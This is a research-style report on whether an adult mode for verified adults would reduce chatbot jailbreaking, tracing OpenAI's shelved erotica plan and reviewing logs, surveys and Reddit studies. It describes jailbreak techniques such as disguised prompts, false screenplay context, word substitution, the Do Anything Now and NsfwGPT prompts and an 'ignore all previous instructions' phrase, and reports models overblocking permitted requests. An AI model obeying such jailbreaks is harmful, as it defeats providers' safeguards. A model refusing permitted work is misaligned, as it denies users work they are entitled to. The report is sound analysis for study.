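# Whether permitting adult content for verified adults reduces jailbreaking

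## What the claim means and what must be true for it to hold

Jailbreaking is wording a request or steering a conversation so that an AI system produces something its provider's rules forbid. People jailbreak image generators and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to get anything from instructions for a dangerous chemical to a sex scene for a novel. In many countries, an adult may lawfully write, buy and read such a scene. The claim is that if providers allow this material for adults who have verified their age, many of the people who now work around the rules will stop, leaving providers freer to guard against uses that do serious damage.

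A setting of this kind is usually called "adult mode". OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT in October 2025 but dropped the plan in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), so nobody has directly tested whether it reduces jailbreaking. The claim therefore rests on an argument with several parts, and there is only indirect evidence about each part.

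### What counts as jailbreaking

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Safeguards are everything a provider uses to enforce its rules. Training teaches the model itself to refuse. Classifiers, which are separate models, label prompts or outputs as allowed or forbidden. Account checks restrict some features to some users. Providers also monitor use, sometimes with human reviewers. GovAI, an AI governance research group, explains in *Preventing AI Misuse* that a user who repeatedly triggers an input filter may be warned, temporarily lose access or be banned.

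Providers often set these layers to block too much. Anthropic says it leaves a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, meaning it blocks some requests it would rather allow so that it can be surer of catching the dangerous ones. Users complain of similar overblocking with sex and romance. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber objected that ChatGPT treated a kiss, or a character's fingers on someone's cheek, as explicit. So some users are refused even though they asked for nothing the rules forbid, and if they rephrase until they get it, that is closer to correcting an error than to breaking a rule.

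A permitted request is not a jailbreak, even when it is about sex. Under OpenAI's draft guidance of May 2024, as described by Brown (2024) in *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'*, the assistant was to answer a blunt question about the mechanics of intercourse and decline to write a "steamy story" about two people on a train. If someone asks for the train story in plain words and the imperfectly trained model writes it, the story breaks a rule, but the request is still not a jailbreak because it involved no trick. The forum post *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* mentions people who had been sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring the app's warnings, and at least some of them probably got sexual content this way.

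Some people leave for a model without restrictions. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and run it at home, where, as GovAI points out, filters and monitoring are currently ineffective. These users have nothing to bypass, so if they switch to a new adult mode, the amount of jailbreaking stays the same.

It is not always clear whether a workaround counts as a jailbreak. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists access to two OpenAI models, the text model GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, over five weeks of workshops. The image generator's moderation system rejected 401 of their 2,092 prompts. Some artists disguised their requests. One, who wanted queer erotic images, asked for two loaves of bread in the style of Tom of Finland, a cartoonist known for homoerotic drawings, which is recognisably an attempt at a jailbreak.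 Others sent the same prompt again, because the system was inconsistent and might accept a prompt it had just blocked. One artist sent a request for a painting of Oedipus and the sphinx three times after two rejections. Whether repetition alone counts as a jailbreak depends on how strictly one reads "wording or steering". OpenAI's policy at the time told users not to circumvent safeguards, and Taylor and colleagues read it as forbidding all of these workarounds.

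Any count of jailbreaks depends on how the term is defined. The survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) asked people who had met a refusal whether they had then tried to get the refused output anyway, and why. That definition includes simply repeating the request, but it leaves out experienced users who disguise their first request and are never refused.

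### Four kinds of sexual content

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "porn" or "NSFW" (not safe for work) for four things that differ in whom they harm, if anyone.

Fictional text about adults, such as stories, romance scenes and roleplay, is the mildest kind of adult content. Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, told NPR in May 2024 that abuse by text can do harm but is less direct and less invasive than abuse by image, and gave a romance scam as an example (Michigan Public, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*). OpenAI's plan stayed within this kind, since its adult mode would have produced only text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

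Explicit images of invented adults are also lawful for adults in many places, and they depict no real person who could be harmed. But a tool that can draw an invented person naked can usually do the same with a real person. Li expected bad actors to exploit any permission for images or video. After xAI's chatbot Grok became more permissive, users made sexualised images of people without their consent.

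Those pictures are non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Checking the user's age does not prevent this harm, which falls on the person in the image. Joanne Jang, who helped write OpenAI's 2024 guidance, told NPR that "enabling deepfakes is out of the question".

Sexual material involving minors, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), stays forbidden under every serious proposal for an adult mode.

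"Lawful adult content" means the fictional text and the images of invented adults. An adult mode would permit only some of it. Someone who jailbreaks an image generator to undress a photograph of a colleague would have no reason to stop, because the mode wouldn't allow that. Neither would someone who wants lawful pictures when the mode offers only prose. Even within prose, a provider has to draw a line, and some adults will want what is just past it. Brown found OpenAI's line hard to locate because the company was open to allowing erotica while a spokesperson said it had no intention of creating "AI-generated pornography".

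### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Much jailbreaking seeks lawful adult content.
2. The people who jailbreak for that content would switch to a permitted route if they had one.
3. The resulting fall in jailbreaking would free safeguards, and the staff who run them, for serious harms.
4. Age checks would keep minors out of the adult mode.
5. Permission for sexual content would not loosen the model's other limits.

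The fall in jailbreaking depends on three shares multiplied together, so it can be small even when each share is substantial. Let *s* be the share of jailbreak attempts that seek lawful adult content, *c* the share of those attempts that the adult mode covers, and *w* the share of covered attempts that users would give up for the permitted route. Some new attempts will also start inside the adult mode, when users push an allowed scene towards a forbidden one. If *n* is the number of these as a share of the old total, the net fall is *s* × *c* × *w* − *n*. All four quantities are unknown for any large chatbot, but as an invented example, if *s* is 40% and *c* and *w* are both 50%, jailbreaking falls by 10% minus *n*.

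Demand for adult content is the easiest condition to overestimate from anecdote. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* found three motives about equally common among people who jailbreak: exploring boundaries, entertainment, and wanting information the chatbot had refused. Any of these could include a wish for erotica. The artists studied by Taylor and colleagues constantly ran into sexual restrictions, but much of their workaround effort went into getting past other restrictions. For example, an adult mode would not have helped one artist who wanted an image critical of the police. The artist found that the image generator blocked "cop" and "police" but accepted "police officer", and used that phrase to make the image.

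Substitution, the move from jailbreaking to a permitted way of getting the same content, sounds close to common sense, and some users talk as though they would welcome it. In the forum thread *Will there ever be an adult model?*, a fiction writer calls workarounds childish and exhausting, adds "I don't want to jailbreak it", and offers to pay extra for a verified adult version. This is weak support for the premise, because a person who dislikes jailbreaking and mostly abstains from it has few jailbreaks to give up. Permission would make this writer happier but barely reduce jailbreaking. Other people jailbreak because they enjoy it. Taylor and colleagues report that most of their artists seemed chiefly interested in auditing the models or trying to break them, and permission to generate adult content is a poor replacement for that.

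The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If hardly anyone jailbreaks for erotica, an adult mode would do little to reduce jailbreaking but might do no harm. If minors can get past the age checks, or if training a model to write sex scenes also makes it easier to talk into breaking its rules on other subjects, the mode could do harm even while the number of jailbreaks falls. Someone can reject all five premises and still favour an adult mode because they think adults should be able to read what they like.

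### Two senses of "reduces"

In the train story, a user tells the chatbot that the passage is for a screenplay, that the director has approved it, and that the characters are married, and the model eventually writes it. Under a rule against erotica, that is a jailbreak. Suppose the provider now permits erotica for verified adults, and the same user, who is verified, sends the same messages out of habit and gets the same passage. That is no longer a jailbreak, so the count falls by one even though the user's behavior hasn't changed.

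This is reclassification, and it follows from the definition alone. No survey or experiment could show that permission fails to reduce jailbreaking in this sense, so such a reduction is not an impressive result. Anthropic does something similar with its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. It publishes them, so it doesn't try to stop people from extracting them and counts such "jailbreaks" as out of scope. Its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks works in a similar way. One example is a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

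The claim is only interesting if behaviour also changes. People would have to stop writing disguised prompts, stop sharing them, or stop trying to get material that remains forbidden. Detecting this requires using the same measure before and after the rule change. Researchers could count attempts to get material that was banned throughout, or uses of known jailbreak techniques whatever their target. If a provider relaxed the rule and reported only a drop in violations, the public would learn very little about whether behaviour had changed.

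Reclassification could still help, because a request that no longer breaks a rule need not trigger a classifier or go to a reviewer, even if the user types the same thing as before. But this benefit depends entirely on the premise about freed safeguards, and its size depends on how much effort those requests were taking up.

### Who has argued for it

The best-known remark on this subject comes from Renée DiResta, then a research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory. When OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 that it was exploring whether to allow explicit material, DiResta agreed that the risks were serious but told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public, "better them offering legal porn with safety in mind" than people getting it from open source models built without such care. Her remark is about where people go for pornography. Like the jailbreak argument, it assumes that people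 will get the material anyway and that they should get it from a careful provider, but the alternative she names is an unrestricted model, not a jailbroken ChatGPT. She could be right even if the number of people jailbreaking ChatGPT stayed the same.

Taylor and colleagues provide evidence that bears more closely on the claim. They propose that designers let users opt in to reduced moderation, as some search engines and social media sites do, instead of banning depictions of sexuality or violence. Separate policies would address harms such as non-consensual intimate imagery. They base this proposal on consent and concern about the silencing of queer expression, and do not predict that it would reduce circumvention. However, their logs show people working around a filter because it blocked lawful art, which is the behaviour the argument starts from. The study cannot show how common this behaviour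 is, because it had only thirteen volunteers, several of whom were deliberately trying to break the system.

The argument appears in full only on OpenAI's user forum, most clearly in *Proposal to OpenAI for the Removal of Restrictions*, a very long post that its author says ChatGPT mostly wrote. The post argues that the ban on erotica drives users into underground communities, where they use "JailBreaks" to make illegal and immoral material out of anyone's sight. It claims that allowing erotica within guidelines would discourage such communities and let OpenAI "maintain visibility and control over the content generated". It supports this by analogy with alcohol prohibition and the legalisation of marijuana. The passage about communities does contain a real mechanism. If people who came for a love scene learn techniques that also work for worse things, then permitting the love scene would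 change their behaviour as well as what counts as jailbreaking. The post gives no evidence that this happens.

Other forum writers don't make the full claim. A later post, also titled *Feature Request*, distinguishes content that providers restrict because it creates a real safety risk from content they restrict because it is for adults, and calls for "better-targeted protections". This is close to the premise about freeing safeguards, but the post doesn't mention jailbreaking.

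No AI company appears to have made the jailbreak argument in public. OpenAI, which had the most obvious occasions to make it, gave other reasons. In 2024 Jang spoke of giving people control and of creative uses that involve sexuality or nudity. In October 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the plan on grounds of adult freedom (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Companies may not want to advertise how often users get past their rules. Jang mentioned circumvention in the NPR interview, but only to say that OpenAI would keep blocking deepfake porn even if malicious users tried to get around the rules.

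## OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, and why it was shelved

### How the written rule changed

OpenAI published its rule on erotica in May 2024, in the draft guidance that contained the steamy train story. That draft was the first version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) separated "defaults", which developers and users could change, from "rules", which they could not. The ban on NSFW content was a rule, as was the ban on instructions for chemical and nuclear weapons. The definition of NSFW had little to do with harm. It covered anything out of place in a professional conversation, including erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unprompted swearing.

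In a comment below the rule, OpenAI said it was "exploring whether we can responsibly provide" such content in age-appropriate contexts, both in ChatGPT and through its API, which lets outside developers build on its models. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), gave the public two weeks to comment. According to TechYes, users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and Altman publicly agreed with the idea in December 2024.

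In the version of February 12, OpenAI (2025) replaced the blanket ban with three tiers:

- **Prohibited content:** the model must never produce this, even when the user supplies the text and only wants a translation. The tier contains one thing, sexual content involving minors.
- **Restricted content:** this includes instructions for making weapons and sensitive personal data. The model may translate, summarise or otherwise transform what the user has supplied, but may add nothing new.
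- **Sensitive content:** this covers erotica and gore, which the model may write where the context makes them appropriate. OpenAI listed scientific, historical, news and creative contexts as examples.

OpenAI presented the new version as a defence of people's freedom to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions" (OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025)). The change was large on paper but made less difference to someone who wanted erotica. The train story appeared again as an example, and an explicit version of it was still a violation. The model could either refuse or write a non-explicit version.

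A short story is surely a creative context, so the example fits poorly with the exception. Perhaps OpenAI meant that a sex scene could belong in a serious novel, while a request for one without that context was just a request for porn. If so, the rule gave users a reason to pretend they were writing a novel. A user who tells ChatGPT that a scene is for a screenplay may be a screenwriter using the exception as intended or someone jailbreaking, and the prompt is the same in both cases.

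The February text was more permissive about explicit material that users had already written. It let the model translate it, paraphrase it or correct its grammar, on the reasoning that someone who already has the material gains little from having it reworked.

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept the ban on explicit stories but changed two details. The approved answers to the train request no longer included a flat refusal. Instead, the approved reply declined the explicit version and offered one that was "non-graphic but still steamy". The rule also now had "system" authority, meaning that OpenAI could override it through instructions it sends to the model, but developers and users could not. OpenAI said it wanted this level partly so that rules could vary with user characteristics such as age. The ban on sexual content involving minors had "root" authority,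 which no message can override.

OpenAI could therefore have permitted erotica on adult accounts while keeping the ban for everyone else. It would still have needed a model that could write the permitted material without also writing prohibited material.

### What Altman promised, and why

On October 14, 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* (2025). The principle he gave was to "treat adult users like adults". MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* reported his explanation that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health, and could relax most of those restrictions now that it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues".

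Two months earlier, in an August interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, Altman had said he was proud of OpenAI for resisting things that would "juice growth or revenue" at the expense of its long-term goals, and gave a "sex bot avatar" as an example. Fortune (2025) compared this with his later statement about erotica. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since a chatbot that will write a sex scene is different from an avatar designed to seduce its user, but the contrast suggests a possible commercial motive. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users". Grok and companion services such as Replika and Character.ai were already competing for these users.

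Some of the demand was for something other than erotica. One person who replied to Altman's post asked why age gates "always have to lead to erotica", and wanted to be treated like an adult without having "perv-mode activated". If this user was working around ChatGPT's caution on other subjects, allowing sex scenes would not have removed the reason to do so.

OpenAI did not give reduced jailbreaking as a reason for the plan in any of these statements. It does treat the likelihood of trickery as a reason to keep at least one rule strict. The Model Spec bars political persuasion tailored to an individual even when the user asks to be persuaded, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. In the passage on erotica, OpenAI mentions support from users, age-appropriate contexts and the danger of deepfakes, but not people who already get around the ban.

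### The product OpenAI was building

The planned mode was narrower than many headlines suggested. Engadget, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was limited to text and that a spokesperson described its output as smut rather than pornography.

OpenAI's plan verified users' ages only loosely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI was relying on age prediction, software that estimates a user's age, rather than on hard identity checks. This helps the argument that permitting adult content reduces jailbreaking, because an adult who doesn't have to show a passport is more likely to use the permitted route. However, the software also lets in some minors.

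The obstacle was partly technical, because OpenAI had to teach its models the new limits as well as change its policy. It had trained them to avoid sexual content, and The Next Web reports that engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenarios involving bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. The article doesn't give rates or describe the training method, so we can't tell how serious the problem was or whether more work would have fixed it.

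### Delays and cancellation

OpenAI missed the December 2025 date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the mode again without setting a new date. The company said it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users" and that "getting the experience right will take more time", as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

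On March 25 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely, and the company confirmed this to the newspaper, according to Android Authority. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision about the product. It also cited the lack of hard data on those effects, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). The Decoder reported that people inside the company had discussed scrapping the project altogether.

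The timing suggests that research was only part of the reason. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator Sora, which ended a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Investors wanted the company to combine ChatGPT with its coding tools in a single "super app" for business, and OpenAI said it would move resources to robotics and software agents. Adult mode was one of several consumer projects it dropped or cut back during this period.

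As of early December 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI had revived the plan. In August, it began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT, without romantic language, to every user it detects as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI thus kept the plan's separation of teenagers from adults but left out the additional content for adults. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that ChatGPT still limited requests for erotica and that the adult mode had no launch date (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

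### The objections

Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, responded to Altman's promise within two weeks in a New York Times essay, *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica'* (2025). Adler drew on OpenAI's trouble with sexual content in the game AI Dungeon in 2021. He worried about users' emotional attachment to chatbots, though he did not think erotica was wrong in itself. He wanted OpenAI to prove that it had mitigated the mental health problems Altman referred to.

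OpenAI had partly done this the day before the essay appeared, when it published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. Adler welcomed the figures but pointed out that OpenAI had given no earlier ones for comparison. A single month's estimate shows how common a problem is, but not whether it has become less common. Testing whether permitting adult content reduces jailbreaking would also require a baseline. Five months later, OpenAI cited missing data as a reason to wait, a position fairly close to Adler's.

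OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and experts, unanimously warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find ways to access the adult content. One member cited people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Cases already before the courts gave this worry a basis. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

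OpenAI continued the project despite the council's concerns. In response to the concern about minors, it told the Wall Street Journal that its age prediction performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. That is true of any age check, but it leaves open how many errors are acceptable when the system controls access to sexual content. OpenAI responded most clearly to the concern about dependence when it cancelled the project and made dependence a subject of its own research.

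The council's warning about minors also complicates the argument that allowing adult content would reduce jailbreaking. A fifteen-year-old who gets past the age check and then asks for a sex scene in plain words has not jailbroken the model. Jailbreaks could therefore fall while some users got around the age check instead.

*OpenAI's NSFW policy* described users sexting with ChatGPT despite the ban. For them, an official mode might have changed little, or made an existing habit easier to keep up. It could also have introduced the practice to people who had never tried it. The harm from dependence that the council feared depends mostly on the size of this second group, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how large either group is.

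Some employees doubted that the feature, and the engineering needed to make a chatbot produce erotica legally, fit a company whose charter commits it to artificial general intelligence that benefits humanity. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web, and Axios found that the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had made them more nervous. OpenAI in effect responded to both groups by shelving the feature. It didn't publicly argue that the product was worth the trouble, and the research it promised addresses the employees' concerns about society better than the investors' concerns about money.

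These were objections to an erotic chatbot, and someone could accept every one of them and still believe that it would have reduced jailbreaking.

### When the policy allows it and the model refuses

After OpenAI promised to allow erotica and before it cancelled the plan, users complained that ChatGPT was stricter than the company's own rules. One thread on OpenAI's forum was titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. A contributor there had asked ChatGPT about the adult content due in December, and it replied that it would never allow explicit content again, despite what Altman had posted.

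That reply is poor evidence about OpenAI's plans, because a chatbot has no special access to its maker's product schedule. The policy also did not clearly permit erotica. It made an exception for creative contexts but gave an explicit story as an example of a violation, so a user and a model could each follow part of the text and reach opposite answers. In another thread, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a user quoted the passage about "grown-up mode" and asked for news. The passage described something OpenAI was exploring, but people could easily have read it as something already granted.

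OpenAI acknowledged, however, that some of the gap was real. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the day the Financial Times reported the cancellation, explained why OpenAI's models did not fully follow the Model Spec. The company usually writes the rules for a point up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind them. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can never cover every situation. A model that gives the right answers in training may have learned them for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in other situations. The Model Spec also covers only the model, while the product has monitoring and other layers of enforcement around it. A writer who gets a refusal can't tell which of these caused it.

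A permitted route can replace jailbreaking only if it works when people try it. If OpenAI had launched the mode and the model had still refused a third of the scenes the new policy allowed, verified adults would have had the same reason as before to rephrase, add a false context or copy a prompt from a forum. They would no longer have been breaking a content rule, but they would have kept the habits and techniques that the mode was meant to make unnecessary.

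### The comparison nobody can make

Because OpenAI shelved the mode, there is no before-and-after data from ChatGPT. Logs from a launch could have provided the best available test of the claim. OpenAI could have given some adults access before others and then compared how often each group tried to get material that stayed forbidden to both, such as sexual images of real people. ChatGPT has more users than any other chatbot, so even a small effect might have been detectable.

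The smaller changes to the written rule don't supply the missing evidence. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it reported that its models followed the document much better than its best system had the previous May. But it measured this on a set of test prompts, not by how often real users tried to get around the rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that some of the improvement might come from the policy changes, which is the reclassification problem again, although it believed most of it came from better training.

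The research OpenAI promised in March 2026 may not show whether permitting adult content reduces jailbreaking. It is meant to study how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people, and it could do that without measuring jailbreaks. The cancellation is weak evidence against the claim, because OpenAI gave up the mode over worries about dependence, minors, reputation and priorities. No account of the decision suggests that a test had found the mode would not reduce jailbreaking.

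## How much jailbreaking is aimed at lawful adult content

OpenAI could probably estimate from its own logs how much jailbreaking is about sex, but neither it nor any other large provider seems to have published a figure. Outsiders must rely on two collections of old chat logs, a survey, some interviews and many Reddit posts. These sources point to very different answers, partly because they measure different things.

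### People, attempts, prompts or results

The "share of jailbreaking" that is sexual could mean a share of the people who jailbreak, their attempts, the jailbreak prompts that circulate in public, or the forbidden outputs that people obtain. Suppose ten people jailbreak a chatbot in one week. Eight want to see whether it will swear, and each writes their own prompt and tries it twice. The other two write erotic role-play, and both paste the same forum prompt 40 times each. Sex then accounts for 20% of the people, 11% of the prompts and 83% of the attempts.

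Something like this happened in real logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who let them collect the transcripts. They gathered about a million conversations and noticed that many users had pasted in jailbreak prompts copied from the internet. They then counted the uses of the seven most prominent prompts. Three of the seven have openly sexual names, such as NsfwGPT. Adding up the figures for those three gives four different answers to the same question:

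| What one counts | Three sexual prompts | All seven prompts | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| Users | 593 | 1,297 | 46% |
| Uses | 6,470 | 9,845 | 66% |
| Successful uses (estimate) | about 4,150 | about 5,100 | 81% |

The gap between users and uses comes mostly from one sexual prompt, which 211 people used an average of 18 times each. Do Anything Now, a well-known general-purpose jailbreak, had 531 users, but they used it only four or five times each.

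The figures are rough. Zhao and colleagues identified users by IP address, and someone who tried two prompts appears twice in the total. A prompt's name also doesn't reliably show what people used it for. Some people surely used Do Anything Now to get sex scenes, which would raise the sexual share. The estimate for successful uses is the least reliable, because Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if an automatic classifier flagged the reply as toxic. A sex scene easily sets off such a classifier, but calm instructions for picking a lock probably don't. This may partly explain why Do Anything Now appears to have worked only 16% of the time, against more than 60% for each of the sexual prompts.

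The number of attempts is the best measure for predicting how far jailbreaking would fall. It is also the best measure for judging whether an adult mode would free up safeguards, since each attempt may trigger a classifier or a review. If a few people make most of the attempts, an adult mode that satisfied them could cut the total sharply, even though most people who jailbreak would carry on as before.

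### Many sexual requests need no jailbreak

OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged about 6% of user messages in WildChat, and 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual. The sexual share of jailbreaking could be different, because the classifier labels subject matter, whether or not the user is attempting a jailbreak. It may flag a plain request for a sex scene and miss a disguised request for something dangerous.

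In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), Zeng, Hasan and He audited a second set of logs, containing about 1.5 million English messages that people sent to 25 models between April and August 2023, largely on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. OpenAI's classifier had flagged 2.58% of the messages as sexual. The researchers also searched for wording typical of jailbreaks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and found it in 0.43%. So even if every message with jailbreak wording had been sexual, more than four in five sexual messages would have contained none of it. Some of those were probably subtler jailbreaks, such as a false claim that a scene is for a screenplay, which a search for set phrases would miss. But some models on the site had few restrictions, so their users could often get sexual content without a jailbreak.

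Many of the jailbreak messages counted were copies. The search matched 6,403 messages but only 2,199 distinct texts, and one version of the Do Anything Now prompt appeared 191 times.

Zeng and colleagues warn against applying their rates to chatbots in general, because the rates come from a site where people go to test models. They also found that the share of users whose first message was abusive or hateful varied about 36-fold between models, or 15-fold after they removed duplicate messages. Since the model had not yet replied, they attribute most of this variation to the kind of user each model attracts. They measured harassment, but sexual requests may well follow the same pattern. People who want erotica go where they expect to get it, so the share of sexual requests on one service is a poor guide to the share on another.

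In an extreme case reported by Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about computer crime, criminals hijacked companies' cloud accounts and used them to run sex chatbots for paying subscribers. Researchers who watched this happen saw more than 75,000 successful calls to the AI model in two days, almost all of them sexual. A provider that included such traffic in its figures could end up measuring the customers of a single illegal business.

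### What people say they want

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask people about their reasons. The most relevant is *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, which appeared in October 2025 but uses answers from June and July 2024. The researchers screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed full answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week.

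Most respondents (58%) had never been refused. Among those who had, 107 said they had not tried to get the output anyway and 231, about two-thirds, said they had. Roughly half of those 231 had tried repeatedly.

Respondents could choose more than one motive, and 129 chose exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 chose fun or entertainment, and 120 chose obtaining desired information. The only remaining option was "Other". No option mentioned sex, so the survey can't show how many of the 231 wanted sexual content. Someone who wanted a sex scene could have chosen fun, or boundaries if they were curious whether the chatbot would write one.

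Only two people gave another reason. One was writing a book and mentioned a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Neither mentioned sex, but that isn't evidence that few people wanted it, because anyone who had already ticked "fun" had no need to explain further, and some would have been embarrassed to. Most of the 120 who wanted information were probably not after erotica, which is mild evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who jailbreaks does it for sex. The survey counted people rather than attempts, so it doesn't show who makes the most attempts.

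In *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed a much more committed group of 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. Some were from Microsoft and Google, and one managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it out of curiosity and for fun, along with some concern about the harm that models might do. Inie and colleagues describe the activity as "limit-seeking" and non-malicious. Such people presumably care less about the forbidden output than about finding a way to get it.

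Inie and colleagues conducted these interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They started with the people who were most active in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others. This method is better at finding people who invent jailbreaks than people who paste them in and don't discuss it. In WildChat, much of the jailbreaking came from copied prompts, and the people who returned to them most often were using the sexual ones. Both findings could be accurate if hobbyists invent many of the techniques out of curiosity and a larger, quieter group uses them for erotica.

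### Complaints about filters and posts about sex

Demand for blocked romance is probably highest on companion and role-play services. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, where users create characters for themselves and others to chat with, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,078 Reddit posts from seven forums. They found that complaints about too little sexual content were "far more common" than complaints about too much. One user reported that the filter had started blocking cuddling and kissing. Some people asked how to get around the filters, and others shared what had worked for them or posted the results, which other users generally admired.

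This is the clearest evidence that filters on romance and sex lead some people to jailbreak, but it doesn't show how many. Kieserman and colleagues gave no counts for either kind of complaint because they wanted to describe the range of users' experiences rather than measure it. They also drew 830 of the posts from discussions of chatbot "addiction", which may have brought in unusually heavy users. People who are happy with a filter also have little reason to write about it.

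Other research on Reddit suggests that complaints are less one-sided. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed posts by people who described romances with AI. It also found discontent after Character.AI and Replika seemed to tighten their limits on sexual role-play, but many posters had the opposite complaint, that bots made unwanted sexual advances.

*Me and My Bot* (Fabes, August 2026) collected 5,504 posts from Reddit communities for users of AI companions and used three language models to sort them by topic. In 970 posts, the main subject was the writer's relationship with their own bot. Sexual role-play was the main topic of 73 of these (7.5%), while companionship and romance each accounted for about 46%. This seems at first to contradict the idea that sex is a major interest.

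Fabes gives several reasons why this may understate sexual use. Some of the forums prohibit explicit material, and people may prefer to keep the subject private. Each post also received only one main topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned sex counted as companionship. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this last point in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They found sexual content in multiple Reddit users' accounts of being addicted to chatbots. Fabes's search terms, which included "soulmate" and "I love" but nothing explicitly sexual, probably lowered the figure too. However, Fabes allows that people may simply not come to these forums to talk about sex.

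The sorting scheme is a bigger problem for using the 7.5% as an estimate of sexual jailbreaking. Fabes put posts about company policy in a separate "technical" category, so a complaint that a new filter had interrupted a love scene would probably have been counted there and not among the 73. Kieserman and colleagues found people asking for workarounds in just that sort of post. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headline findings suggest. Fabes measured how often people choose sex as a topic when they write about their relationship with a bot. They could do so rarely even if most people who jailbreak these bots do it for sex.

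### Sexual content that would stay banned

Not all sexual jailbreaking seeks lawful adult content, and some of the people involved are minors. *MinorBench* (2025) analyzes two sets of school chatbot logs, one with 26,525 prompts, and reports a significant number of questions about sex. One student asked for a story about someone making love with ChatGPT, and the chatbot wrote it. Character.AI also had many young users when Kieserman and colleagues collected their data. It did not announce a ban on under-18s until October 2025, and some of the posters mentioned classes and homework. An adult mode would exclude these users if its age checks worked.

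In other cases, the fictional character is a minor. Kieserman and colleagues examined 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI. Of the 344 with a stated age, about a fifth involved someone aged 13 to 17. Many were probably innocent, since school stories and characters from Japanese comics are popular on the site. But the researchers also found scenarios that suggested intimacy between an adult and a minor, or between family members. Fiction about incest between adults is lawful in many places, but OpenAI's engineers had tried to filter it out of the planned adult mode, so users who wanted it would still have had a reason to jailbreak.

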